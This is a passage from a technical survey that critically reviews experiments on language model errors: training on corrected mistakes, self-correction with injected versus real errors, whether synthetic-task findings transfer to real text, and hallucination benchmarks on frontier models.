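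The test does not isolate the design's intended benefit. Separating the Reasoner from the Talker blocks only errors that arise when the Talker chooses tokens. The Reasoner still reads the corrupted input, so errors in the input can affect its vectors from the start. An error in one of the Reasoner's own vectors can also affect all the later ones.

In a second experiment, Liu, Chen and Woodruff added random noise to the internal vectors and compared the JEPA-Reasoner with COCONUT, a model that reasons in vectors and writes tokens within a single network. The JEPA-Reasoner was more accurate at every noise level, including zero. At the highest level, its accuracy fell from 45.9% to 44.7%, and COCONUT's fell from 37.4% to 36.3%. Both models lost about one percentage point, so the result is better evidence of the JEPA-Reasoner's higher accuracy than of greater robustness to noise.

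These scores are not comparable with Allen-Zhu and Li's. Liu, Chen and Woodruff score only four symbols, by exact match, while Allen-Zhu and Li accept any valid continuation but require the whole string to be correct. Exact matching marks valid alternatives as wrong, which probably contributes to the low accuracy on the third and fourth symbols even with clean input.

### Recognising invalid strings

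Writing a valid string and recognising an invalid one are different tasks. Jerad and colleagues trained transformers to classify whole strings as valid or invalid. They tested whether it helped to repeat some layers more often for longer inputs (looping) and to append blank symbols as extra room for intermediate results (padding).

Theory favours both looping and padding. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise every context-free language at every length. This limit does not conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's success, because their strings never exceed 729 symbols. Jerad and colleagues prove that looping and padding together overcome the limit if the number of times the layers repeat grows with the logarithm of the string length N, and the number of blank symbols grows with N⁶. For a string of 300 symbols, N⁶ is about 700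 trillion. If every string has at most one possible tree, N³ is enough, or 27 million, with somewhat more looping.

In practice, the gains were small and inconsistent. The table shows the best accuracy from five random seeds. These runs used far less padding than the general proof requires.

| Language | Ordinary transformer | Looping | Looping and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's, then b's | 90% | 94% | 93% |
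| Nested brackets, one type | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Nested brackets, two types | 83% | 84% | 87% |
| Palindromes | 68% | 67% | 72% |
| True Boolean formulas, operators between their inputs | 80% | 78% | 81% |
| True Boolean formulas, operators after their inputs | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The largest gain was on the last language, for which the theory predicts that looping alone is enough, but the best model still got a quarter of its classifications wrong. A model of this kind would not reliably detect whether its own output had broken a rule.

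### Longer inputs and deeper computations

A model can also fail on error-free input that is longer or more complex than its training data. Length and complexity often grow together, so researchers need to vary them separately to find the cause. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) do this to study learning by training small models on grammars whose complexity and nesting depth they control.

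In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) tested generalisation on two puzzles instead of a grammar. In one, the model predicts which cells a hole punch would pierce after a series of paper folds. In the other, it tracks marked cells as the rows and columns of a grid shift. They trained small transformers on sheets and grids of up to 6 × 6 with one to four steps, then tested them on 8 × 8 versions, on five to eight steps, and on both together.

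The study compared two changes: replacing absolute position encodings with rotary ones (RoPE), and adding state supervision, which trains the model's internal vectors to encode the exact state of the puzzle after each step. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right.

| Test | Neither | RoPE | State supervision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, more steps | 2.1% | 65.1% | 2.6% | 66.7% |
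| Folding, larger sheet | 17.1% | 19.1% | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| Folding, both | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Grid, more steps | 9.3% | 57.5% | 6.3% | 59.8% |
| Grid, larger grid | 31.4% | 30.9% | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Grid, both | 4.5% | 22.4% | 3.8% | 22.5% |

In the table, RoPE accounts for nearly all of the improvement on more steps, state supervision does nothing useful by itself, and neither change solves the larger puzzles. These results do not support Gokul and Meher's claim in their abstract that RoPE gives generalisation to longer inputs and state supervision gives generalisation to more steps. Allen-Zhu and Li also found a benefit from rotary position encodings, which, like relative ones, worked better than absolute ones on their hardest grammars, but they did not test strings beyond the training lengths.

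State supervision may matter more in larger models. When Gokul and Meher added it to RoPE, the gain on more steps was zero in a model with 3.5 million parameters, 0.4 percentage points in one with 11 million and 8.2 points in one with 26 million. State supervision helped the largest model with all five random seeds.

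## Does training on examples of mistakes teach a model to correct its own?

Training on corrected mistakes can make a model much more accurate, but there is less evidence that it teaches the model to catch its own mistakes. Ye and colleagues found that a transformer trained from scratch solved many more hard arithmetic problems when its training data included corrected mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models in a similar way. The models learned to correct errors the experimenters inserted, but in most tests they missed errors that a model had made while solving a problem.

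### Word problems as dependency graphs

Ye and colleagues use a program to write problems in the style of primary-school arithmetic. Each problem describes quantities and how to compute some of them from others. These relations form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it. A solver can compute a quantity only after finding all the quantities that point to it. To keep the arithmetic easy, the problems use only the remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7.

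One problem asks how many backpacks Central High has. The solution takes six steps:

| Step | Quantity | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School daypacks in each dance studio | Stated in the problem | 17 |
| 2 | Messenger backpacks in each film studio | Stated in the problem | 13 |
| 3 | Film studios at Central High | Step 1 + step 2 | 7 |
| 4 | School daypacks in each film studio | 12 + step 2 + step 3 | 9 |
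| 5 | All backpacks in each film studio | Step 2 + step 4 | 22 |
| 6 | Backpacks at Central High | Step 3 × step 5 | 16 |

The problem also describes quantities that do not affect the answer, such as the number of dance studios at Riverview High. The model has to work out which quantities it needs and find an order in which it can compute them.

To create retry data, the program might insert the beginning of step 4 right after step 1, before the numbers of messenger backpacks and film studios are known. The unfinished sentence is followed by a marker retracting it, and the solution continues with step 2. The wrong sentence stops before it gives a number, so no false value enters the solution.

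The retry rate r is the probability that the program inserts a wrong beginning before a step. After each insertion, it inserts another with the same probability, so the average number of wrong beginnings per step is r/(1 − r). A retry rate of 20% gives an average of one for every four steps, and 50% gives one for every step.

### Accuracy by problem length and retry rate

Ye and colleagues used a GPT-2-style model with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 39 billion tokens of problems that take up to 15 operations, then tested it on problems that take up to 23. They used the same number of tokens at every retry rate, so a higher rate meant fewer training problems. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

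| Training solutions | 15 operations | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 99.1% | 92.0% | 88.4% | 84.5% | 77.7% |
| Retry rate 5% | 99.7% | 94.8% | 93.0% | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| Retry rate 10% | 99.7% | 97.1% | 95.8% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Retry rate 20% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 91.6% |
| Retry rate 50% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 93.6% |
| Retry rate 50%, mistakes masked | 100% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 96.8% | 94.8% |

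The benefit was largest on problems longer than any in the training data. Models trained on a harder set, with up to 21 operations, showed the same pattern. On problems with 32 operations, a retry rate of 50% raised accuracy from 84.0% to 93.9%. Each figure is the best of four results, from two random seeds and two ways of generating the answer, so it may be slightly too high.

Masking leaves the wrong beginnings in the text but excludes them from the loss, so the model does not learn to produce them. Here, it changed average accuracy across all the test sets by at most 0.2 percentage points at any retry rate.

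Training on so many mistakes did not make the models write many of their own. Suppose the retry rate is 50%, and two quantities could correctly come next in a solution while eight others are not ready. Each correct quantity then has a probability of 25%, and each wrong one about 6%. A model that picks the most probable continuation therefore still makes a correct choice. Low sampling temperatures helped the models trained on corrupted grammar strings for the same reason. At a retry rate of 20%, the models withdrew fewer than 0.3 sentences per problem on average. At 50%, they withdrew two to four, and masking reduced this number. Their correct solutions also contained almost no unnecessary steps.

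### Cheaper mistakes

In ordinary worked solutions, no program tracks which quantities are ready to compute. Ye and colleagues therefore tested two easier ways to make retry data. One inserts a quantity from a later step of the same solution as a mistake. This requires no understanding of the problem, but some of these quantities are ready to compute at that point, so the "mistake" may be a valid step. The other inserts any quantity from the problem that has not yet appeared in the solution, including those the answer does not need.

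The table gives the average accuracy over all the test sets. The model trained on error-free solutions scored 91.8%.

| Retry rate | Real mistakes | Quantities from later steps | Any unused quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 92.6% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% | 88.9% |

Up to a retry rate of 20%, taking quantities from later steps worked almost as well as using real mistakes. At 50%, it was much worse than using no mistakes. A likely reason is that the marker withdraws many valid steps, so a model trained on this data learns to abandon correct work. Higher retry rates therefore help consistently only if the mistakes are real.

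### Beam search and regeneration

Beam search also lets a model trained on error-free solutions try alternatives without retry data. It keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes and prefers the most probable ones. Keeping 16 or 32 candidates barely improved accuracy, as expected if the model makes mistakes because it assigns the highest probability to the wrong step.

Regenerating a step whenever a detector finds a mistake also helped little. The detector was 99% accurate, but that figure covers all quantities, most of which are easy to judge. When the model had made a mistake, probing its internal activations revealed the problem only about 60% of the time. Testing a detector on arbitrary quantities can therefore greatly overstate how well it catches the model's own errors.

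### Can fine-tuning replace pretraining?

Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned models pretrained on error-free solutions, using retry data at a rate of 20%. They compared LoRA, which trains small added matrices, with fine-tuning all the weights. The scores are again averages over all the test sets.

| Training | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8% | – |
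| Then LoRA, rank 4 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Then LoRA, rank 32 | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Then LoRA, rank 256 | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Then fine-tuning all weights | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Pretraining on retry data from the start | 96.2% | 96.3% |

LoRA brought almost no benefit, and at low ranks it made the model worse. Masking mattered much more here than in pretraining. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining, and a model pretrained on retry data for the same total number of tokens did about as well. Ye and colleagues conclude that mistakes and corrections belong in the pretraining data, but their results show only that fine-tuning doesn't reduce the training required.

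They also describe rank 256 as almost equivalent to full fine-tuning. But they applied LoRA only to the token embeddings and two kinds of attention matrix, leaving the feed-forward layers frozen. The failure could mean that correction requires changes in those layers, rather than more trainable weights in general.

In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit in an existing pretrained model. They continued training all the weights of OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter code model, on 9,135 database questions with worked solutions. Adding mistakes taken from later steps to the solutions raised the share of correct database queries from 54.7% to 58.7%. With LoRA, training on solutions with mistakes gave at most 50.1%. They did not run LoRA on error-free solutions, so this low score may reflect a weakness of LoRA on the task rather than a failure to learn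 from mistakes.

### Injecting errors into pretrained models' training data

Wu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on inserted errors would lead pretrained models to correct their own mistakes. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). For each model and task, they fine-tuned one version on correct solutions only and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors.

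In one task, the models multiplied two four-digit numbers step by step. A correct solution might add 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The program replaces this step with a wrong sum of 106,252, the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct sum. Masking kept the models from learning to write the wrong sum.

The other task was Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, where a model was allowed to fill a cell only if it had exactly one possible number left. Half of the inserted errors were invalid moves, and the other half were moves that filled a cell that still had more than one possible number.

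To make the multiplication errors realistic, Wu and colleagues studied the errors that fine-tuned models made. Half of the errors they inserted into additions were missing or extra carries, and the rest changed digits or added a small random number. They then collected 100 solutions with real errors from each model and sampled 10,000 inserted errors for each step that had gone wrong. The samples included the model's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

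Despite this coverage, accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points in every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points in Qwen and Llama but not at all in Gemma. The models started from very different accuracies after fine-tuning on correct solutions. Qwen solved 92% of the multiplication problems and Llama 2%, while Llama solved 52.2% of the Sudoku puzzles.

### Inserted errors and real ones

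To test correction directly, Wu and colleagues cut off solutions just after the first error and had the models trained on corrections continue them. They counted an error as recognised if the model's next step flagged a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The errors came either from the program or from the version of the model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Real errors recognised |
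|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen often failed to correct real multiplication errors even when it recognised them. It corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of real ones. When it failed to correct a real error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time. Sampling at higher temperatures did not close the gap for any model, and neither did giving the correction more weight in Qwen's training loss.

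Wu and colleagues call the real errors on-policy, but those errors came from a different version of the model than the one tested. A model trained on corrections may make somewhat different errors. The coverage figures also apply only to multiplication, so recognition on Sudoku may have fallen to 8% because the inserted errors were the wrong kind. The Gemma result on multiplication is stronger evidence, since recognition fell to 20% even though the inserted errors covered 99% of the real ones.

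One possible explanation is that an error's context matters as much as its type. Suppose a model checks each step by repeating the calculation. A four-digit multiplication takes seven steps (four products and three additions), so a model that solves 92% of problems gets about 99% of steps right. The program inserts errors at random steps, and repeating the calculation would reveal nearly all of them. But if the model itself got a step wrong, it will probably get the same wrong result again, and either miss the error or flag a mistake and then produce the same wrong result.

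By this estimate, only about 1% of the errors inserted into Qwen's training data were at steps it would have got wrong anyway. The coverage test misses this problem because it starts from steps where the model failed. However, Qwen recognised 78% of real errors, so it cannot have relied only on repeating its own calculations. Wu and colleagues also report that more complex ways of choosing where to insert errors did not help, but they do not describe these methods.

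*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar contrast in models not trained on these tasks. It placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 open models, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 5,306 examples of correction reduced this gap by 76%, so a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve how well models correct inserted errors.

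But when Tsui presented the models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. The rate is low partly because he counted only errors that the models had already missed once. Still, the result suggests that real errors are hard for models to recognise even when they don't have to contradict themselves.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

The amount of training is one possible explanation for the failure of Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning. Their published settings imply at most about 41 million tokens, nearly a thousand times fewer than Ye and colleagues used when they successfully fine-tuned all the weights of a pretrained model. That success means that starting from a pretrained model is not enough to explain the failure. The gain in *RetrySQL* from 9,135 examples suggests that a small dataset can help too, but the gain was modest, and the study did not measure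 how many of its own errors the model corrected.

The mistakes also differ in how hard they are to check and repair. In the word problems, the model can check whether a quantity is ready by looking for the values it depends on. If some are missing, it can move on to one that is ready. In multiplication, it has to repeat a calculation that has just gone wrong, and only one result is correct. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is easier than finding one, yet Qwen recognised fewer real errors there than in multiplication. The difficulty of checking therefore cannot fully explain the results, although noticing that a cell still has two possible numbers takes more work than noticing a repeated number.

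The studies may also disagree less than they seem to, because retry data could improve accuracy without teaching correction. Each withdrawn sentence marks a quantity as not ready, which could help the model avoid making the mistake. Ye and colleagues report how often their models withdrew a sentence, but not what share of its own mistakes each model caught. At a retry rate of 20%, the models withdrew sentences often enough to account for the whole gain on problems with 23 operations, but some of those withdrawals may have been unnecessary.

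The Sudoku results also suggest that some of the extra accuracy came from making fewer errors or correcting them later. Qwen recognised only 8% of real errors, so immediate correction could have rescued at most 8% of the solutions that went wrong. Even if every puzzle had gone wrong at first, that would not fully explain a gain of about 10 percentage points.

An experiment on the word problems could separate these explanations. It would train one model from scratch and fine-tune another on the same number of retry tokens, then cut off each model's solutions after its own first mistake, as in the multiplication test. A second run would prevent the models from using the withdrawal marker:

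- If accuracy stayed high without the marker, the retry data would mainly be preventing mistakes.
- If only the model trained from scratch caught its own mistakes, the training method would explain the disagreement.
- If both models caught them, repeating the experiment on multiplication with equally long training would show whether the kind of mistake matters.
- If neither did, the next step would be to replace the random mistakes with the models' own, keeping their type and number the same. An improvement would show that the context of the mistakes matters.

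### Training on a model's own failures

Several methods published in 2026 take their examples from the model's own failed attempts. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes a model on correct solutions, then has it continue from partial ones while a program checks its steps. When an attempt fails, the method adds an example in which the model returns to the last step before the attempt went wrong. This is repeated over several rounds so that the examples reflect the model's current errors.

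In their clearest test, the model has to get from a start to a goal in a maze-like graph. It can see only the moves available from its current position, and a wrong turn may not lead to a dead end until several moves later. They also used Sudoku and Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks.

| Task | Qwen3 model | Trained on correct solutions only | Also trained on its own attempts |
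|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 0.6B parameters | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 4B | 65% | 82% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 4B | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 4B | 29.4% | 50.4% |

In the hidden graph task, a small model can learn to backtrack from only 300 training problems. But the graph reveals each dead end, so the model does not have to detect the error. In all of these tasks, the software also deletes the failed steps when the model backtracks, and in the Sudoku runs in the table it adds a note on why they failed. A model that writes one continuous solution does not get this help.

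Backtracking also explains only part of the improvement. In Blocksworld, the model trained on its own attempts solved nearly 700 problems that the other model did not, and backtracking contributed to about 11% of them. The training data also included the model's successful attempts, which may account for much of the rest. On Sudoku, extra training on failed attempts made the model better at choosing where to backtrack to, but usually lowered the share of puzzles it solved.

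Beresnev and colleagues did not compare these failures with artificial ones, so their results cannot show that a model's own errors make better training data. *Learning from Failures* (2026) comes closer to this comparison. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its failed attempts. These attempts come either from the current model or from the model before training began. Using current failures improved the results by a further 3.91%. Both sets contain real errors, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping the examples up to date but does not show whether real errors work better than artificial ones.

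There is also a theoretical reason to prefer training on the model's current errors. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) analyses a model that makes a series of attempts, each with the earlier ones in its context. If the model trains on a fixed set of histories, its own history drifts further from them with each attempt. An error of ε on the training histories can then grow to about kε on attempt k, so the total over K attempts grows with K². If the model instead trains on its own histories and averages an error of ε on them, the total grows only with K. For an error of 1% and 20 attempts, the totals are about 2.1 and 0.2, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that the model can reach this low error on its own histories, which is the difficult part in the multiplication and Sudoku experiments.

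The new methods differ in whether they mask the mistakes. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) has the model continue from its own faulty partial solutions and trains it only on the continuations. *LogicTrack* (2026) trains the model on both correct steps and the wrong ones it abandoned during a search checked by a logic solver. Masking hardly mattered when Ye and colleagues pretrained on retry data, but it helped when they fine-tuned with LoRA, so it may be the safer choice for fine-tuning.

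Even verified corrections of real errors do not always help. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a pilot study with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A teacher with access to the solution wrote corrections that continued from the models' errors, and a program checked them. Training on these corrections made the models better at predicting similar ones for new questions. But when the models continued from an error themselves, they reached the right answer less often than models trained without the corrections. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test sets had only 25 and 20 questions. Still, the study shows why a lower loss on corrections is not enough to show that a model has learned to make them.

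## Do failures found in small models explain failures in large ones?

Large language models show several of the same failures as compact ones. But researchers have traced these failures to a shared cause in only a few cases, all in models much smaller than those in commercial use. Nobody knows what fraction of the false answers users receive comes from these causes.

### Three claims about transfer

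The claim that small models explain the failures of large ones can mean three things. The weakest is that the same failure occurs in a large model. To test this, researchers need a task with a known right answer in which they vary only the condition they suspect causes the failure, such as how long ago a value last changed. The English version of the flip-flop task was such a test, though the models may have misunderstood the task.

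A stronger version of the claim is that the same mechanism causes the failure in both models. Similar behaviour does not establish this. Ravfogel and colleagues found a truth signal in both their one-layer model and Pythia. Normalisation created the signal in the one-layer model, but they saw no sign that it did so in Pythia. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from an intervention in the large model. Researchers would change only the part of the network or the training data that corresponds to the cause proposed for the small model, then check whether the errors change as predicted.

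The strongest version of the claim is that a mechanism found in small models accounts for a large share of the errors large models make in ordinary use. Testing this requires a representative sample of answers from ordinary use and a count of the errors that disappear when the mechanism is disabled. If 10% of a model's answers are false and disabling the mechanism lowers this to 9%, the mechanism accounts for a tenth of the errors. The shares for different mechanisms can add up to more than 100%, because one error can depend on several of them. For example, a model invents a birthplace when it lacks the fact and answers anyway, so either supplying the fact or teaching the model to decline would prevent the error.

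The evidence is most extensive for the damage done by fine-tuning on new facts. Zucchet and colleagues found this damage in a 44-million-parameter model, and other groups found related damage in Google's PaLM 2 and in pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. These results support the first claim. Kaplan and colleagues also tested the mechanism by freezing layers and changing the names of invented places, but only in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None of these studies measured how many false answers in ordinary use come from such fine-tuning.

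### Differences in facts, tasks and size

The facts in synthetic datasets are mostly atomic, and a model encounters each one a limited number of times. Much real knowledge is repeated in thousands of documents and connected to other facts, so a model can often infer what it has not memorised. An experiment on invented birthplaces therefore provides little evidence about why a model would be wrong about something well known. Synthetic data is a better match for the arbitrary facts that production models also have to handle, such as birthdays and reference numbers. Guo and Li found the same trade-off for real ISBNs as for random digits.

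The number of times a model sees each fact in training can also change a result. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu (2025) compares how many facts different model designs can store after 100 exposures to each. He chose this number because the differences between designs shrink after 1,000 exposures, when even transformers without feed-forward layers store facts about as efficiently as other designs. A weakness found with rarely repeated facts may therefore not apply to common ones.

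Most compact models also learn a single task, while a production model learns many at once. Isolating a task lets experimenters identify the cause of a failure, but it can also create failures that a broader mixture of tasks would prevent. In Allen-Zhu's example, a model trained on questions that need one or three steps of reasoning, but none that need two, may learn the three-step questions only after very long training, and unpredictably. Experimenters can add the missing tasks to a synthetic dataset only if they know which ones matter.

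Size is a more obvious difference. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store the six attributes of about 270 million invented people, compared with the 64,000 in the usual biography dataset. The memory argument still applies at that size because it depends on the ratio of facts to memory, and a larger model usually trains on more facts. Outsiders can't easily judge whether production models are close to the limit, because developers rarely publish both a model's size and the contents of its training data.

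Some failures of small models may only reflect slow learning. Allen-Zhu gives every model the same limited amount of training, and cautions that a model that fails one of his tasks might still be able to learn it. A failure at one model size and training length is therefore not enough to predict whether a larger model will fail too. Repeating the experiment at several sizes provides better evidence. With the knowledge graph, for example, larger models gave false answers about training facts less often.

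Results can also differ between runs of the same experiment. Some of the flip-flop transformers made errors while others with the same design and training data made none. Researchers can estimate the odds of a failure from repeated runs, but a developer cannot use those odds to determine whether a particular large model has the problem. Models from two runs may also solve a task by different internal methods, so a mechanism found in one may be missing from the other. But compact models take so little compute that researchers can train them hundreds of times, find out which solutions are common, and then look for those in the large model.

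### Rankings on synthetic tasks and on real text

One way to check a synthetic result is to repeat the experiment with ordinary text, in a model that a university can afford to train. Allen-Zhu argues that such experiments are often too noisy to be useful. He trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 points on one test of extracting information from documents. The model designs being compared typically differ by 1–2 points.

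The models also could not combine two facts in the prompt. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, every model was right 30–36% of the time, about the same as guessing among the three years (33%). Because all the models scored near chance, this test cannot show which design is better at reasoning.

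Allen-Zhu therefore uses five synthetic tasks, each meant to isolate one ability. The models have to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

| Task | Ability | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Depth of reasoning | Finds the item k links after a given one, from a shuffled list of links |
| Brevo | Breadth of reasoning | Lists everything an item depends on, in a valid order |
| Capo | Storing facts | Memorises invented biographies |
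| Mano | Calculating with memorised facts | Evaluates nested sums and products, keeping the remainder after division by 23 |
| Lano | Nested structure | Writes strings that obey a context-free grammar |

The models had 8 or 12 layers, and the largest was about the size of the smallest GPT-2, except on the Capo task, which used a wider range of sizes. Allen-Zhu trained them from scratch and compared transformers with three designs that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state: gated linear attention (GLA), Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet. He also tested his own addition, the Canon layer, which mixes each token's internal vector with those of the three tokens before it.

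Differences of 1–2 points on real text became very large on these tasks. On one version of Depo, a transformer with rotary position encoding was almost always wrong when it had to follow four links. With Canon layers, it was right more than half the time on eight links. Synthetic tasks are also noisy. On Mano, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, even when the scores compared were the best from two seeds and four learning rates. To reduce the influence of chance, the designs were compared across three levels of difficulty and four model sizes.

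The table compares his main findings on synthetic tasks with the results on real text. Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet already contain a short convolution, which does much the same job as a Canon layer.

| Change or comparison | Synthetic tasks | Real text (1.3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers in a transformer without position encoding | About as good as rotary encoding | About as good as rotary encoding |
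| Canon layers in GLA | Raise it at least to Mamba2's level | Raise it above Mamba2, level with Gated DeltaNet |
| Mamba2 without its convolution | Falls to GLA's level | Falls to GLA's level |
| Gated DeltaNet without its convolution | Fails on Mano and Lano | Hardly changes |
| Transformers against the other three designs, all with Canon layers | Follow chains 2–4 times as long | Retrieve information from the text better, but all guess on two-step questions |
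| Canon layers in a transformer with rotary encoding | Lengthen the chains it can follow 2–4 times | No clear difference |

The agreement is substantial but incomplete, and Allen-Zhu compares individual findings rather than reporting an overall correlation. The Mamba2 result is the most informative, because removing the same component had the same effect in both settings. The Gated DeltaNet result is the clearest mismatch. The large benefit of Canon layers to an ordinary transformer also did not appear on real text at this scale.

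Allen-Zhu says the runs were too small and noisy to reveal the benefit. This is plausible, but a prediction is hard to refute if every disagreement can be blamed on noise. Larger runs are a fairer test, and he reports that the benefit becomes clear in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of real data. He calls these results preliminary, and they were not in the version submitted to the NeurIPS conference, which accepted the paper.

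When synthetic tasks and real text agree on which design is better, that is only weak evidence about hallucination. Suppose design A gives false answers to 10% of synthetic questions and design B to 20%, while on real questions the figures are 1% and 2%. The ranking is the same, but the error rates differ tenfold, and the errors could have different causes. None of the five tasks lets a model decline to answer, so they cannot test whether it answers when it should not. On Capo, the three other designs stored about 40% more than transformers. Storing facts is the ability most relevant to open-domain hallucination, but Allen-Zhu does not list this result, or any other about storing facts, among the findings that are consistent on real text.

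### Failures that remain in production models

Most compact models in these experiments receive no further training after the synthetic task. Developers of production models also fine-tune them on example conversations and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. They often let the model search the web, run programs or reason at length before answering. Each of these steps could remove a failure that exists after pretraining or introduce a new one. Researchers can address this by running controlled tests on the finished models.

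Liu and colleagues, who also proposed the reference-world definition of hallucination, do this in *HalluWorld*. The benchmark has 839 questions about gridworlds, 350 about chess positions and 529 about computer terminal sessions. A grid level is a set of rooms containing objects, doors and hazards. Software tracks the true state of the grid and the chessboard, so no human has to label the answers.

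The worlds vary in four ways:

- **Complexity:** The grid levels include tours of three, five and seven zones. The hardest chess questions follow games of dozens of moves.
- **Visibility:** Some rooms stay sealed, and some chess questions give only the moves and no board.
- **Change over time:** A river carries objects a fixed distance at each step, and a flood covers one more row of the room at each step.
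- **Conflicting sources:** Notices in the grid may be out of date or false, and the model should trust what it has observed instead. In chess, a line of text describing the board may have two pieces swapped.

Liu and colleagues tested production models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6. Newer versions of several of these are already in use. The table gives the error rates of two of the strongest models, both with a medium amount of reasoning. The chess results are for positions without the extra line of text.

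| Type of question | GPT-5.5, grid | Opus 4.6, grid | GPT-5.5, chess | Opus 4.6, chess | GPT-5.5, terminal | Opus 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the current state | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0% | 22.7% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Remembering earlier states | 5.9% | 3.8% | 0% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Working out consequences | 25.3% | 25.2% | 1.0% | 48.0% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Judging whether the evidence is sufficient | 0.1% | 3.4% | – | – | 23.1% | 39.4% |
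| Combining several sources or skills | 2.7% | 4.7% | 0% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 9.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that frontier models have nearly solved the task of reading directly observable information. The grid results support this, but Opus 4.6 answered 22.7% of the corresponding chess questions incorrectly. Those questions ask, for instance, whether another piece defends a pawn, which requires more than reading the contents of one square.

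The two weaknesses that persisted most clearly in GPT-5.5, the strongest model, were each specific to one world. It failed a quarter of the questions about consequences in the grid but only about 1% of those in chess and the terminal. It almost always recognised insufficient evidence in the grid but got 23% of such questions wrong in the terminal. If a failure on one test does not predict failure on another within the same model, a failure in a compact model is even weaker evidence of how a production model will behave on a different task.

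The terminal result is also less certain than the figure suggests. Liu and colleagues interpret it as overclaiming, in which a model gives a definite answer when it should say that it cannot tell. But in both of their worked examples of this type, the right answer is "contradicted", so the session does settle the matter. Some of the errors could therefore be overly cautious answers. In addition, a language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the terminal questions and rated whether they could be answered. The experimenters also cut the middle out of sessions longer than 60,000 characters, which may sometimes have removed the necessary evidence.

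Performance on combined levels is hard to predict from performance on isolated skills. In a level with only a flood, Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning made no errors, while o3 got 43.3% of questions wrong. In a level that combined the flood with fire and a notice giving false timings, Opus 4.6 got 46.7% wrong and o3 got 30.8% wrong. The models' ranking reversed, but the false notice may have contributed, so the reversal can't be attributed to the combination of hazards alone.

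Liu and colleagues also report that models consistently trust written notices over what they observe. In chess, the misleading line of text raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. The evidence from the grid is mixed. Liu and colleagues highlight a level where Opus 4.6 made more errors with an accurate notice (42.0%) than without one (28.4%), but across all 15 model settings for that level, the notice lowered the error rate in 8 and raised it in 5.

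Extended reasoning made the largest difference in chess, where GPT-5.5 was wrong on 48.3% of questions without it and 0.3% with it. A compact model that must answer immediately may be much more like GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning than with it. Reasoning did not help with consequences in the grid, where it raised the error rate of Opus 4.6 from 20.1% to 25.2%. In the main comparisons, models without extended reasoning could write at most 256 tokens, so the benefits of reasoning may come partly from being allowed to write more.

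The way a model takes part in a test also affects its error rate. GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 5% of the main grid questions. In a separate experiment, it was wrong 27% of the time when it answered while moving through the grid, and 41% when it only received a record of the same moves. None of these figures is an estimate of how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use.

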